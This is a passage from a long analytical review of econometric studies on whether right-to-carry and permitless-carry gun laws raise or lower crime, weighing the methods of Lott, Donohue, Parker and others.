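| Murder | −8.5% | −1,570 |
| Rape | −5% | −4,177 |
| Aggravated assault | −7% | −60,363 |
| Robbery | −2.2% | −11,898 |
| Property crime | +2.7% | +247,165 |

Lott and Mustard explained the rise in property crime as substitution, with criminals turning to thefts in which they were unlikely to meet an armed victim. Using estimates of what each crime costs its victims, they put the net gain at $6.2 billion a year, most of it from fewer murders. In the published article, they rounded the number of murders prevented down to about 1,500 a year and lowered the gain to at least $5.74 billion.

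Some of Lott and Mustard's further checks support the deterrence story. If populous counties had been the strictest about issuing concealed-carry permits, the law should have had the largest effect there, and it apparently did. Murder fell by 12% in very large counties, over seven times the fall in a county of average population. But when they let each state have its own trend, property crime fell along with violent crime, so the shift from violent to property crime they had described disappeared.

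They also looked for a closer measure of how many people carry guns, and obtained county permit counts for three states. In Pennsylvania's larger counties, more permits went with fewer murders, rapes and assaults. When they included the smaller counties, the results for rape, assault and overall violent crime were no longer statistically significant, possibly because rural residents were getting permits to hunt. In Oregon only the result for larceny was significant, and in Arizona, where the law was new, none was.

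### A single shift or a change in trend

The equation above assumes that a law moves crime once and that it then stays at the new level. But permits accumulate over years, so deterrence might too. Lott and Mustard therefore also used a trend version, which replaces b × Lᵢₜ with

s × Rᵢₜ + d × Sᵢₜ.

For an adopting county, R is the number of years since adoption, negative for years before it. S is 0 before adoption and equals R afterwards. The trend in crime is s before the law and s + d afterwards, so d estimates the law's effect on the yearly change in crime.

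The two versions can give very different results from the same data. Suppose an index of crime climbs from 100 to 110 in the five years before a law and returns to 100 in the five years after it. The single-shift version estimates zero effect because the average is the same before and after, while the trend version estimates a large benefit because a rise of 2 points a year became a fall of 2 points a year. Lott argued that the real data looked like this upside-down V.

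Such a pattern could also appear without any deterrence. If legislators loosen carry laws after crime has jumped, and crime then returns to normal, the law will appear to have reduced it. Lott and Mustard did find that adopting states had low but rising crime. They tried to solve the problem with instruments, which are variables that influence whether a state adopts a law but don't otherwise affect crime. Their instruments included National Rifle Association membership and the Republican vote, but also the crime rates themselves, which don't meet that condition.

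Ayres and Donohue (2002), in *Shooting Down the More Guns, Less Crime Hypothesis*, showed how much the choice of instruments affected the results. Using instruments close to Lott's, they estimated that the laws cut violent crime by 61%, an implausibly large effect. When they dropped crime levels from the instruments, the estimated reduction was only about 9%.

Plassmann and Whitley (2003), in *Confirming "More Guns, Less Crime"*, had a better answer to the objection that crime was simply returning to normal. They left out the year of adoption and the two years on either side, and their results hardly changed. They also noted that crime in adopting states, relative to other states, fell well below its level before the rise. That makes a simple return to normal unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a separate crime wave in the comparison states.

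### How the crack epidemic could produce a false benefit

Crack cocaine spread through many large American cities in the second half of the 1980s, and murder rose with it. Several states that adopted shall-issue laws in those years were fairly rural. The year effects can't correct for this difference, since they remove only changes that were the same in every state.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. A rural state adopts a shall-issue law that has no effect at all, and an urban state keeps its old rules. These are their murders per 100,000 people:

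| | Before the law | During the crack years | After the crack years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural state, adopts the law | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Urban state, does not | 10 | 12 | 8 |

If an analyst's data end during the crack years, murder is flat in the rural state that adopted the law and up 20% in the urban state that did not. Difference-in-differences assumes that murder would also have risen 20% in the rural state without the law. The estimated ratio is 1 / 1.2, or 0.83, so the law appears to have cut murder by 17% even though it had no effect.

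An analyst who compares the first column with the last gets 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, and concludes that the same law raised murder by 25%. The error is larger for a state that adopts the law at the height of the epidemic. Its murder rate stays at 5 while the urban state's falls from 12 to 8, so the law seems to have raised murder by 50%. The confounder that makes the law look beneficial in early-adopting states therefore makes it look harmful in late-adopting ones.

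The real figures followed much the same pattern. Ayres and Donohue found that murder rose steeply into the early 1990s in states that never adopted a shall-issue law, or adopted one only in the 1990s, but not in states that adopted one between 1977 and 1989. Using only state and year effects, they estimated that the laws cut murder by 8.3% if the data ended in 1992. When they extended the data to 1999, the estimated effect on murder was close to zero, and the laws appeared to increase all eight other categories of crime, with robbery up by almost 16%. They rightly called this second result naive too, because crime had by then fallen unusually far in the states without the laws.

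Lott and Mustard had added the price of cocaine to their equation, and the estimated benefits of concealed-carry laws grew. This was a weak test, because they lacked prices for 1988 and 1989, when several states were adopting the laws, and their price data did not reflect differences between cities. A county with a violent crack market could therefore be assigned the same price as a quiet county nearby.

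Plassmann and Whitley gave each region of the country its own year effects, so that a crime wave in the Northeast would no longer count in favor of a law in the South. This was an improvement, but crack also affected cities and the countryside differently within each region. Donohue and colleagues later chose the comparison states more carefully, using synthetic control, which matches each state that adopted a law to a weighted mix of other states. They estimated that violent crime was 13–15% higher ten years after adoption than it would have been without the law.

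In *Concealed-Gun-Carrying Laws and Violent Crime*, Ludwig (1998) used teenagers as a comparison group within the states that adopted concealed-carry laws. Teenagers were generally too young to get a permit, so he reasoned that the laws should protect adults more. Subtracting the change for juveniles from the change for adults removes the effect of an unrelated crime wave, if it hits both groups equally. Ludwig compared this difference in adopting states with the difference elsewhere and found that the laws had, if anything, raised the adult murder rate.

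Ludwig's design controls for anything that affects adults and teenagers equally, which the county equation can't do. But crack may have raised killings of teenagers faster than killings of adults, as many criminologists think. If so, the gap between adults and teenagers narrowed most in the states with the most crack, and compared with those states, adults in the adopting states would seem to have become less safe. Armed adults may also protect the teenagers around them, as Lott and Mustard's argument about hidden guns would suggest, in which case the comparison would miss part of the benefit. Ludwig's result is good evidence against a large benefit confined to adults, but much weaker evidence that the laws did harm.

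### Florida and the other adopters

In *Do Right-to-Carry Laws Deter Violent Crime?*, Black and Nagin (1998) reanalyzed Lott and Mustard's data for large counties, estimating a separate effect for each state to see whether the benefit appeared across the adopting states or only in some of them. The effects varied widely, and when Black and Nagin left out Florida, they could detect no effect on murder or rape. Lott and Mustard had attributed $5.1 billion of their estimated $6.6 billion gain from reduced violence to reductions in these two crimes.

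Lott (1998) replied that the results depended on Florida in fewer than 1% of the regressions he had reported. That reply is weak if those regressions concern the crimes that account for most of the benefit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a review of Lott's book that contains two stronger replies. First, after Black and Nagin removed small counties, three of the ten states had only one county left, so wide variation among the state estimates was to be expected. Second, Florida contained almost a quarter of the counties where the law had changed, and few findings in economics would survive if critics could choose that much of the data to remove. The figure must refer to large counties, since Florida has only 67 of the roughly 700 counties in the ten states.

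There was also reason to doubt the Florida results, because about 125,000 Cuban refugees arrived in the Mariel boatlift in 1980 and 1981 and crime in the state rose sharply. Lott answered that the boatlift came seven years before Florida's law and that crime had since subsided. Ayres and Donohue noted that this doesn't resolve the problem for the single-shift version, which compares the average after the law with the average of all the years before it. A spike in 1981 raises the earlier average, so the later years still look better by comparison.

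Ayres and Donohue extended the county data to 1997, which added 13 states and Philadelphia, which Pennsylvania had at first exempted from its law. Plassmann and Whitley objected that Lott had already published results through 1996, so the extension added only one year. They were right about what Lott had published, but the longer data still changed the single-shift results. Violent crime as a whole no longer fell. Murder was nearly 8% lower and rape just over 3% lower, while property crime was 8% higher. Ayres and Donohue found it hard to imagine murderers and rapists turning to theft on that scale.

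They then estimated a separate shift for each of the 24 jurisdictions and each of nine crime categories, allowing every state its own trend. Of the 216 estimates, 68 were statistically significant increases and 27 were significant decreases. Murder rose significantly in eight jurisdictions and fell in four.

These counts can be consistent with an average fall in murder. Murder fell in Florida and Georgia, which are large and adopted early, and a single national estimate gives more weight to populous states with many years of data after the law. Suppose two states of equal size adopt laws with opposite effects. If one contributes ten years with 10% less crime and the other a single year with 10% more, the average is a fall of about 8%. Counting states goes to the opposite extreme by giving Montana the same weight as Texas.

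Plassmann and Whitley found a serious weakness in the state estimates that Ayres and Donohue used to calculate costs over five years. Much of the projected loss came from a few states, including Kentucky, where murder supposedly rose by 42%, and Louisiana, where it rose by 34%. Both had adopted their laws in 1996, so the data covered only one full year under them. Louisiana had issued just 160 permits before 1997, and it is hard to see how so few could have caused such an increase.

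### The initial jump and the later decline

Ayres and Donohue also combined the two versions of the equation, allowing a law to cause both an immediate shift and a change in trend. This hybrid fitted the data significantly better than either simpler version in most crime categories. But it oddly showed crime jumping when a law passed and then declining each year.

For violent crime in the data through 1992, the estimated jump was 6.7%, followed by a decline of 2 percentage points a year. That put crime 4.7% higher in the first year and 3.3% lower in the fifth. It averaged 0.7% higher over the first five years and would average 4.3% lower over ten, so whether the estimates favor the law depends on how many years the analyst includes.

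In *The Debate on Shall-Issue Laws* (2008), Moody and Marvell argued that Ayres and Donohue had found a net increase in crime only because they stopped their analysis at five years, and that including a sixth would have shown a net benefit. They added data through 2000, controlled for crack cocaine, and still found an early increase followed by a larger decline. Because states usually keep these laws, Moody and Marvell considered the longer period the relevant one.

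They were right that five years is an arbitrary place to stop, but the later years rest on fewer states. In Ayres and Donohue's state data, all 25 adopters contribute up to the third year after adoption, and then the recent ones begin to drop out of the data. If the early adopters happened to do better, crime will seem to decline as the law ages, even if it declines in no individual state. Ayres and Donohue suspected that this explained the whole pattern, including the initial jump.

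Plassmann and Whitley explained the jump differently. If crime falls slowly at first and then faster, a straight line fitted to the years after the law has to start too high. They recommended estimating each year separately, and did so using Ayres and Donohue's yearly figures. By the sixth year, robbery had fallen by 8% in the county data and 12% in the state data, and murder by at least 10%. They calculated that the net rise in murder in the first year, 3.4%, was well within the margin of error.

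This convincingly answers the claim that the laws caused an immediate surge in crime. The later declines could still reflect a changing mix of states, because estimating each year separately doesn't keep the same states in the sample. From the fourteenth year on, the state estimates were based on Maine alone. Plassmann and Whitley said those last years deserved very little weight.

The fall in robbery matters because Ayres and Donohue regarded it as the main test of deterrence. Robbers usually confront strangers in public, where a concealed gun is most likely to be present. Yet after Ayres and Donohue corrected an error in the single-shift version, it showed no fall in robbery. Lott replied that the category also includes robberies of banks and homes, so there was no reason to expect it to fall more than other violent crimes. That is a fair point about the category, but if muggers are deterred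 by fear of their victims, there should still be fewer muggings.

### Faults in the county crime data

The FBI builds its county figures from the reports of local police agencies, and some agencies report for only part of a year or not at all. Recorded crime can also change when actual crime doesn't. Lott and Mustard left out Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, for 1981 to 1984 because a change in officer training had made reported crime jump. They also noticed that even for murder, the crime police should count best, the FBI's county rates had a correlation of less than 0.7 with rates from death records.

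Michael Maltz and Joseph Targonski, who examined the county files, thought they were too poor to support Lott's work. The method for filling in missing reports also changed in 1994, and the official guide to the data warned users not to compare later years with earlier ones. The year effects would absorb this change if it had affected all counties equally, but Ayres and Donohue thought this unlikely. The warning applies equally to their own county results through 1997 and their opponents' results through 2000.

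The arrest rate is also a problem because it is the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes, which is undefined for a county with no crimes that year. The regression omits such counties for that year. Together with missing reports, this removed about 48% of the county observations for murder. Ayres and Donohue objected that selecting data by the outcome being studied can bias the estimate.

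Plassmann and Whitley replied that putting the counties with no murders back into the ordinary equation creates the opposite bias, because their murder rates can only stay at zero or rise, however good the law is. They instead used a Poisson model, which suits counts that are often zero, and still found that murder fell by almost 17% between the year of adoption and the eighth year after it. This met the objection about missing counties, but their software could not adjust the margins of error to account for counties in the same state sharing the same law.

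The original study covered three thousand counties, but only ten states changed their laws. If something else happened in Georgia in 1990, it may have affected all of the state's counties at once, so treating them as separate experiments makes the result look far more certain than it is. When Ayres and Donohue adjusted for this, statistical significance fell dramatically in both Lott's equations and their own. Lott and Mustard had argued that their county effects solved the problem, but those effects remove only permanent differences between counties. Moody and Marvell did make the adjustment.

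Part of the dispute was over plain mistakes. Lott's book reported that shall-issue laws cut robbery by 2.2%. Ayres and Donohue traced this result to Lott's counting the laws from the year after they passed in Florida and Georgia, but from the year they passed in the other states. With consistent dates, the effect on robbery vanished. They also found that, in his trend results, Lott had copied down the wrong figure for violent crime and dated three states' laws too early. After they corrected the dates, the number of crime categories with a significant fall went from five of nine to three (murder, rape and robbery), so the corrections weakened Lott's case but did not refute it.

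The dispute over Plassmann and Whitley's data was more damaging. They had reported that murder fell by 1.5% to 2.3% for each additional year a right-to-carry law was in force. Their two opponents replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* that the new county data contained extensive coding errors, and that the support for "more guns, less crime" disappeared when the errors were fixed. When a National Research Council panel reviewed the research soon afterwards, 15 of its 16 academic members judged it inadequate to show whether the laws raised or lowered crime, according to *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report*.

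## Newer comparisons of states that loosened carry laws

The National Research Council panel used data that ended in 2000. By 2014, eleven more states had adopted right-to-carry laws and the crack epidemic had faded, so later researchers had much more to compare. They also had to deal with a fault in the standard regression that both sides had overlooked for years.

### When the comparison states already have the law

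The early regressions compared each adopting state with all the others, including states that had adopted the law before it. Including those earlier adopters is not a problem if a law changes the crime rate once and the effect then stays the same. But permits accumulate over the years, so the effect may grow.

Suppose a law adds 2 points a year to a crime index in every state that adopts it, and nothing else affects crime. One state adopts it in 1990 and another in 2000, both starting from 100. From 2000 to 2005, the index rises from 100 to 110 in the late state and from 120 to 130 in the early one. Difference-in-differences subtracts the early state's rise from the late state's and estimates an effect of zero, even though the law raised crime in both. If the law's harm had grown over time and the early state's index had risen by 15 points instead, the law would appear to have reduced crime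 in the late state by 5 points.

A regression on many states averages comparisons like this one with sound ones, and readers can't tell from the final estimate how much the bad ones contributed. The bias can hide a growing benefit just as easily. If the laws reduce crime a little more each year, late adopters will look worse than early ones even while they benefit. In *Do Right-to-Carry Concealed Weapons Laws Still Reduce Crime?*, Moody and Lott raise this objection to recent studies that find harm, because those studies compare late adopters with states that already had the laws. The objection is valid for ordinary regressions, but it also applies to Lott's own. VerBruggen notes that rejecting this type of regression means discarding much of the research on carry laws.

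### A comparison state for Texas

Synthetic control avoids the problem by keeping states that already have the law out of the comparison. In their 2019 article, Donohue and colleagues applied it to 33 states that adopted right-to-carry laws between 1981 and 2007. For each adopter, they drew comparison states only from the nine that still had no such law in 2014 and those that adopted one at least ten years after it did. A computer program then weighted these states so that their combined past violent crime came as close as possible to the adopter's. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the synthetic state is always a weighted average of real ones.

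The Texas law took effect at the start of 1996. The program's best match was 57.7% California, 32.6% Wisconsin and 9.7% Nebraska, which followed the rises and falls in Texas fairly closely from 1977 to 1995. These are the violent crimes per 100,000 residents afterwards:

| | 1996 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 644.4 | 517.3 | −19.7% |
| Synthetic Texas | 622.3 | 429.6 | −31.0% |
| Texas above synthetic Texas | 3.6% | 20.4% | +16.9 points |

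Donohue and colleagues subtracted the gap that already existed in 1996 and attributed the remaining 16.9% to the law. Texans would have had no way to notice this, because crime in their state was falling. Lott quotes a Texas district attorney who dropped his opposition to the law after seeing what followed.

VerBruggen finds the match unconvincing because a blue West Coast state and a purple Upper Midwestern one make up nine-tenths of the comparison for Texas. The states' politics matter less than he suggests, because the method has to match Texas's crime trend before the law. The large weight on California is a more serious weakness. If crime there fell after 1996 for local reasons, such as better policing, the method would count the resulting gap as harm done by the Texas law.

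### How well the matches held up

Averaged across all the states and weighted by population, violent crime was about the same as in the synthetic states in the first year after adoption, 6.9% higher in the fifth year and 14.3% higher in the tenth. Estimates for single states were far less believable, ranging from 16.5% less crime in Maine to 80.2% more in Montana.

Maine shows how a poor match produces a strange result. Donohue and colleagues measured fit by dividing the typical yearly error before the law by the state's average crime rate. The typical error was almost the same in Maine and Texas, at about 37 crimes per 100,000 people. But Texas averaged 617 violent crimes per 100,000 and Maine 186, so the error was 6% of the average in Texas and almost 20% in Maine. By the time Maine adopted its law, its crime rate was already 37.9% below that of its synthetic version. When the researchers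 left out the five worst matches, including Maine, the average effect after ten years barely changed, at 13.7%.

Donohue and colleagues also tested whether the method would find effects where there were none. They gave states 500 sets of random adoption dates and repeated the analysis for each set. Only 3.2% of the sets produced a tenth-year effect as large as the real one, though 9.4% did for the fifth year. In another test, they pretended that every state had adopted its law five years early. With a perfect method, the estimated effect before the real law began would have been zero. It was 3.2% for violent crime, which was within the margin of error, but 7.8% for murder and 6.9% for property crime. They therefore put little weight on their murder and property results, which were not statistically significant anyway.

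Replacing their control variables with Lott and Mustard's gave nearly the same estimate, 14.2%. This agreement is only weak support for the result, because the program already matched states on violent crime in every earlier year, which leaves other variables little influence. The choice of comparison states mattered more. Without California, New York and Hawaii, the tenth-year estimate fell to 8.9%. It was still statistically significant, but the drop suggests that part of the 14.3% came from years of unusually low crime in a few states that had kept their strict rules.

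An ordinary regression in the same article gave an average increase of 9.0%. The researchers checked it with an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each year before and after a law and so shows when crime began to change. The estimates were almost flat for the eight years before adoption and then rose for ten years. The regression's comparison group still included states that had adopted the laws earlier, but if the harm grows with time, this flaw would tend to make the estimate too low.

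### Gun theft and policing in large cities

If looser carry laws raise crime through stolen guns and strained police forces, both should appear in police records. Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *More Guns, More Unintended Consequences*, looked for them in 47 large cities. They estimated that gun theft rose by 35%, just short of statistical significance. The clearance rate, the share of violent crimes that police solve, fell by 13%. Robberies with guns rose by 32%, whereas the deterrence argument predicts that they would fall.

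The 2023 revision by Donohue and colleagues, based on 65 cities with more than 250,000 people, raised the estimated increase in gun theft to 50% and put the fall in the clearance rate at 9%. Violent crime rose by 20%. When they repeated the analysis with a method designed for laws adopted at different times, theft still rose by about 45%, while the estimated fall in the clearance rate doubled to 18% but became less certain. The direction of these effects is therefore more dependable than their size. In the smallest cities they studied, with 100,000 to 126,000 people, violent crime rose by only 2%, which could easily be chance.

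Gun theft still rose by about 36% when the researchers controlled for the value of other stolen property, to account for any general rise in theft. Their evidence that gun theft and weaker policing caused the added violence is less convincing. Cities with larger increases in gun theft tended to have larger increases in violent crime, but that pattern could also be due to chance. They calculated that gun theft and weaker policing together explain between 26% and 31% of the added violence, which is best read as a rough guess.

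In a 2024 paper, Moody and Lott tested the same two channels and found that neither gun theft nor the clearance rate was related to the number of permits. According to the NRA's *Carry Laws Don't Increase Gun Theft, Decrease Police Effectiveness* (2024), they used the number of permit holders instead of the date of the law, and controlled for burglary. Counting permits is an improvement in one respect, because a law that hardly anyone uses should have little effect. But it misses people who carry without a permit, and Moody and Lott themselves thought it might be too early to judge permitless carry.

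The NRA adds that only 6.4% of prisoners who had a gun during their crime said they had stolen it. This is weak evidence of how many of the guns were stolen, since a prisoner who bought a stolen gun on the street would report buying it.

### Which permit rules matter

In a 2022 study, Mitchell Doucette and colleagues also used synthetic control to compare right-to-carry laws with different permit rules. VerBruggen reports that they found gun assaults rose by about 10% after states adopted right-to-carry laws. But in states that denied permits to people convicted of violent misdemeanors, gun violence didn't change measurably. If that is right, a state could avoid much of the harm while still giving most adults a permit.

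The same study found no clear change in gun homicides but a 9% rise in homicides without guns. It is hard to see why more gun carrying would cause that rise, unless it also weakened the police. A confounder is at least as likely an explanation, and it could have affected the estimate for gun assaults too.

Doucette's group extended this work to permitless carry in *Deregulation of public civilian gun carrying and violent crimes*, which covers 1981 to 2019. Nonfatal shootings and other gun assaults rose by 32% when states that had required permits and training dropped both, according to The Trace (2024). But in *Beyond Bruen*, Donohue, Benavides and colleagues (2024) studied state rules from 2000 to 2022 and found that higher fees and longer training had little effect on public safety or on how many people got licenses. Both findings could be true if requiring some training matters but the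 number of hours does not. The effect of training could also be too small for either group to measure well.

### Parker's study of permitless carry

Most studies combine permitless carry with shall-issue laws. Early studies of permitless carry alone mostly found no effect or a fall in crime, but many used yearly data or covered only a few states. In *Jumping the Gun* (2026), Susan Parker of Northwestern University used monthly police records to study eleven states that dropped their permit requirement between 2015 and 2019.

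Her summary for the Rockefeller Institute lists them as Idaho, Kansas, Kentucky, Maine, Mississippi, Missouri, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wyoming. Wyoming is probably a mistake for West Virginia, because Wyoming had dropped its requirement before 2013 and she mentions West Virginia elsewhere in the summary.

Parker's method is a stacked event study. It builds a separate dataset, called a stack, around each adoption, with police agencies in the adopting states and agencies in states that did not adopt. It then analyzes all the stacks together. No state that has already changed its law can serve as a comparison for a later one, which removes the bias from staggered adoption. Slides from Parker's *Jumping the Gun* (2025), an earlier version, give the equation, which in slightly different notation is

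ln E(Yᵢₜₖ) = Σ βₜ × Treatᵢₜₖ + γᵢₖ + δₜₖ + ln(populationᵢ).

- E(Yᵢₜₖ) is the number of crimes expected at police agency i in month t of stack k.
- Treatᵢₜₖ marks agencies in the adopting states, separately for each month from 24 before the law to 12 after it.
- βₜ is the estimated effect in that month.
- γᵢₖ and δₜₖ are like Lott and Mustard's county and year effects, but for each police agency and each calendar month within a stack.

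She estimated that violent crime rose by about 7% in the 12 months after adoption. Assaults with firearms rose by about 12%, and by about 15% in public places, while serious assaults without firearms did not change significantly. This contrast is the study's best evidence, because a general rise in violence or better police record-keeping should have raised both kinds of assault.

Property crime did not change either, so Parker found no sign of the shift toward theft that Lott and Mustard had described.

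Police recorded about 14% fewer weapons violations, most of which involve concealed carry, and made over 20% fewer arrests for them. Some of this drop was automatic, since carrying without a permit was no longer a crime for legal gun owners. But officers also say that without permits they find it hard to tell who may legally carry a gun. If they stopped checking, people barred from having guns could carry them with less risk of being caught, and some of the added violence might come from those people rather than from newly legal carriers.

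### The rise before the laws took effect

Firearm assaults began to rise after the legislatures passed the laws but several months before they took effect. Parker had allowed for this by comparing each month with the one 12 months before the law took effect, instead of the usual month just before. She attributes the early rise to gun owners carrying more as soon as they heard that the rules would change. She cites a national survey in which the number of owners who carried concealed guns rose from about 9 million to 16 million between 2015 and 2019.

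The explanation is plausible but unproven. Until a law took effect, carrying without a permit was still illegal, so the early rise had to come from permit holders who carried more often or from people who ignored the old rule. The survey covers the whole country, so it can't show whether carrying rose faster in the adopting states. Gun violence may also have been rising there for some other reason, in which case an earlier baseline makes the estimated effect larger. Assaults without guns didn't change, but that doesn't rule out another cause, since it might have affected only gun crime.

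Li and DeSimone's *Effect of Permitless Carry on Deaths & Crime* also found an early effect, a rise in handgun deaths of roughly 2% to 4%, depending on the version of the equation. A second study with an early effect makes a fluke less likely, though the same confounder could affect both studies. Comparing states where the law took effect within weeks of passage with states where it took many months could help separate the explanations. If the news changed behavior, assaults should start rising at passage in both groups.

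Parker names two main limits in her summary for the Rockefeller Institute. The states she studied are mostly rural and have less gun violence than the country as a whole, so the results may not apply to Texas, Florida or Ohio, which dropped their permit requirements later. She also followed crime for only one year after each law, too short a time to show whether the violence fades as police adapt or grows as more guns are stolen.

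### Moody and Marvell on small states

Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell criticized the 2019 synthetic-control study the year it appeared. They argued against giving populous states more weight, and when they weighted all states equally, the increase in violent crime in the ordinary regression largely disappeared. In their own synthetic-control analysis, 14 states had significant increases in violent crime and 12 had significant decreases.

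Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019), in *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime*, replied that weighting states equally measures the wrong thing. Moody and Marvell's own method implied that violent crime rose by 19.5% in Texas and fell by 36% in Wyoming. The simple average is a fall of about 8%, but Texas has 28 million people and Wyoming 600,000, so the population-weighted average is a rise of about 18%. This is a good reason to weight by population when the aim is to measure total harm. It doesn't explain why the weighted and unweighted averages differ so much, and Donohue and colleagues conceded that the difference is probably a sign of a misspecified regression.

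Their other criticisms were more damaging. Moody and Marvell's regression treated North and South Dakota as if they had never adopted right-to-carry laws, though both did so in 1985. In the synthetic-control analysis, Idaho had 290 violent crimes per 100,000 people in the first full year of its law, and synthetic Idaho had 500. Most of that gap existed before the law, but Moody and Marvell counted all of it as a benefit.

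Donohue and colleagues then averaged their opponents' state estimates, weighted by population, and got an increase of 7.2% in the first year and 16.3% in the tenth. They said this confirmed their result. But these figures also include gaps that existed before the laws, and including such gaps is the mistake they had just criticized. The growth of about 9 points between the first and tenth years is more believable.

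Moody and Lott also reported in 2022 that shall-issue and permitless laws reduce homicide. In *Estimating the Effect of US Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide*, Bondy, Cai and Donohue (2024) ran an event study on their model and found that homicide trends in adopting states already differed from those in other states before the laws. Because of that earlier difference, the model can't show whether the laws reduced or increased homicide.

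### VerBruggen on murder and violent crime

VerBruggen's main objection is that the recent studies find the clearest increases in violent crime as a whole, most of which doesn't involve guns. Guns make violence deadlier, so a law that puts more of them on the street should show up first in murders. Murders are also much better recorded than assaults, which enter the statistics only if someone reports them and the police write them down.

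He is right about the records, but the lack of a clear effect on murder is weaker evidence than it seems. The ordinary regression by Donohue and colleagues estimated an effect on murder of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10% to +11%, so the data are consistent with murder having risen by the same 9% as violent crime. Parker's study, published four years after his critique, also answers part of it, since the added violence she found was in assaults with guns.

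VerBruggen also ran his own estimates on state data from 1981 to 2019, using several of the new methods for studying laws that states adopt at different times. With control variables, none showed a significant effect on murder or violent crime, and some estimates were positive while others were negative. Without control variables, two of the new methods showed notable increases in violent crime. He concludes that better methods won't settle the dispute, because analysts still have too many defensible choices.

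He also describes a study by William English that used the share of residents with permits, instead of the state's carry law, as its measure and found no effect on violent crime. English had permit data for only 408 of the 1,067 combinations of state and year he needed and estimated the rest. Errors in those estimates could easily hide a modest effect.

### The states that *Bruen* changed

The *Bruen* decision could be a better test than any of these laws, because judges imposed the change on states that didn't want it, regardless of their crime trends. The Outdoor Wire (2026) lists eight states that now have to issue permits: California, Delaware, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island. But it groups them with eight others that recently adopted permitless carry, which is a different kind of legal change.

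Published estimates of the effect in the eight *Bruen* states are hard to find, and *Beyond Bruen* doesn't provide one, since its data end in the year of the ruling. The states also made the effect harder to measure by adding new restrictions at the same time. New York, for example, banned guns in private businesses unless the owner put up a sign allowing them, and Hawaii, California, Maryland and New Jersey adopted similar rules. An analyst who found no rise in crime after 2022 couldn't tell whether wider carrying is harmless or the new restrictions worked.

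That may change soon. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Hawaii's version in *Wolford*, and according to *Stanford's John Donohue on the Supreme Court's Affirmation of Gun Rights* (2026), the rules in California, Maryland and New Jersey are likely to be struck down too. If the rules end at different times, researchers could compare crime in each state before and after its rule ended. They will have to choose the comparison states carefully, because *Bruen* eliminated the group of strict states that Donohue and colleagues relied on.

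## How much the estimates depend on the analyst's assumptions

To estimate the effect of a right-to-carry law, researchers must choose the years, the comparison states, the control variables and the form of the equation. Economists call these choices a specification. Leaving out Florida changed the early results, and leaving out California, New York and Hawaii shrank a later estimate. A few researchers now study how much the estimates change across specifications instead of defending one.

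### Why data can't choose the control variables

Most of the county equations in this dispute control for the arrest rate. Suppose that after a state adopts a right-to-carry law, arrests fall and robbery rises by 1%, but an analyst who holds the arrest rate constant estimates that the law reduced robbery by 2%. If a budget cut caused the drop in arrests, the analyst is right. If the law caused the drop by taking up police time, as Donohue and colleagues suspect, then the law raised robbery by 1%, because the lost arrests are part of its effect. The crime and arrest figures are the same in both cases, so checking which equation fits them better can't show which estimate is right.

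Theory doesn't help much either. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) point out in *Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime* that the standard economic theory treats crime as a choice based on costs and benefits, but doesn't specify which measures of income, age or policing belong in the equation.

Statistical significance is weaker evidence for an estimate than many readers assume. A margin of error shows how much an estimate could vary by chance if the specification is right, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the specification is wrong. With enough data, both the 1% rise and the 2% fall could be highly significant. Analysts also often see their results before deciding which ones to emphasize. *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018) reports that some researchers produce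 as many as 100 estimates of a policy's effect and then use their own judgment to choose among them. Choosing this way can mislead even an honest analyst, who may look harder for mistakes in an equation that gives an unexpected answer.

### Manski and Pepper's bounds

Nobody can observe how much crime Virginia would have had without its right-to-carry law. In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) studied the law by comparing Virginia with Maryland and Illinois, which had no such law at the time. They assumed that, without the law, the change in Virginia's crime could differ from the change in the comparison state's by no more than an amount the analyst states. This bounded-variation assumption is weaker than assuming that the two changes would have been equal.

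An example with invented values of a crime index shows how this works:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 100 | 108 | +8 |
| Maryland | 120 | 132 | +12 |
| Illinois | 150 | 153 | +3 |

Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −4 points if Virginia is compared with Maryland and +5 if it is compared with Illinois. Let δ be the largest amount by which Virginia's change without the law could have differed from Maryland's. Without the law, crime in Virginia would have risen by between 12 − δ and 12 + δ points. It actually rose by 8, so the law's effect lies between −4 − δ and −4 + δ. The same reasoning with Illinois gives a range from 5 − δ to 5 + δ.

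| δ | Range using Maryland | Range using Illinois | Effects consistent with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | +5 | none |
| 3 | −7 to −1 | +2 to +8 | none |
| 6 | −10 to +2 | −1 to +11 | −1 to +2 |
| 10 | −14 to +6 | −5 to +15 | −5 to +6 |

These ranges are bounds that reflect doubt about what crime would have been without the law, rather than chance, so they don't shrink with more data as a margin of error does. The table also shows that δ can be too small. If δ is 3 points, no value for the law's effect fits both comparisons, so at least one of the two assumptions must be false. If δ is 6 points, both can be true, but the analyst can't tell whether the law raised or lowered crime.

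An analyst can also assume a limit on how much Virginia's crime rate would have changed over time without the law, or on how much it would have differed from Maryland's in the same year. Under the assumptions they thought worth considering, Manski and Pepper found that right-to-carry laws increased some crimes, decreased others, and had effects on the rest that varied over time. This is evidence against the claim that the law simply raised or lowered crime in Virginia, but other states may have had different results.

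Bounds make the assumption visible, so a reader who thinks 3 points is too strict can look at the row for 6, but the bounds don't show which row is right. An analyst might set δ from how far the states had diverged in the past, but something new may make them diverge more. Suppose Virginia's law had no effect, and its index rose by 8 points, 4 fewer than Maryland's, because crack raised crime more in Maryland. If the two states had never diverged by more than 3 points before crack, the analyst would choose δ = 3 and wrongly conclude that the law reduced crime by between 1 and 7 points.

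### Which choices changed the estimates most

Durlauf and colleagues used the county data from Lott's website for 1979 to 2000 and combined seven choices that researchers had made or could reasonably have made. This gave them 624 distinct models each for violent crime and property crime. They dropped the half that gave populous counties more weight, because each of those fitted the data worse than every model without weights.

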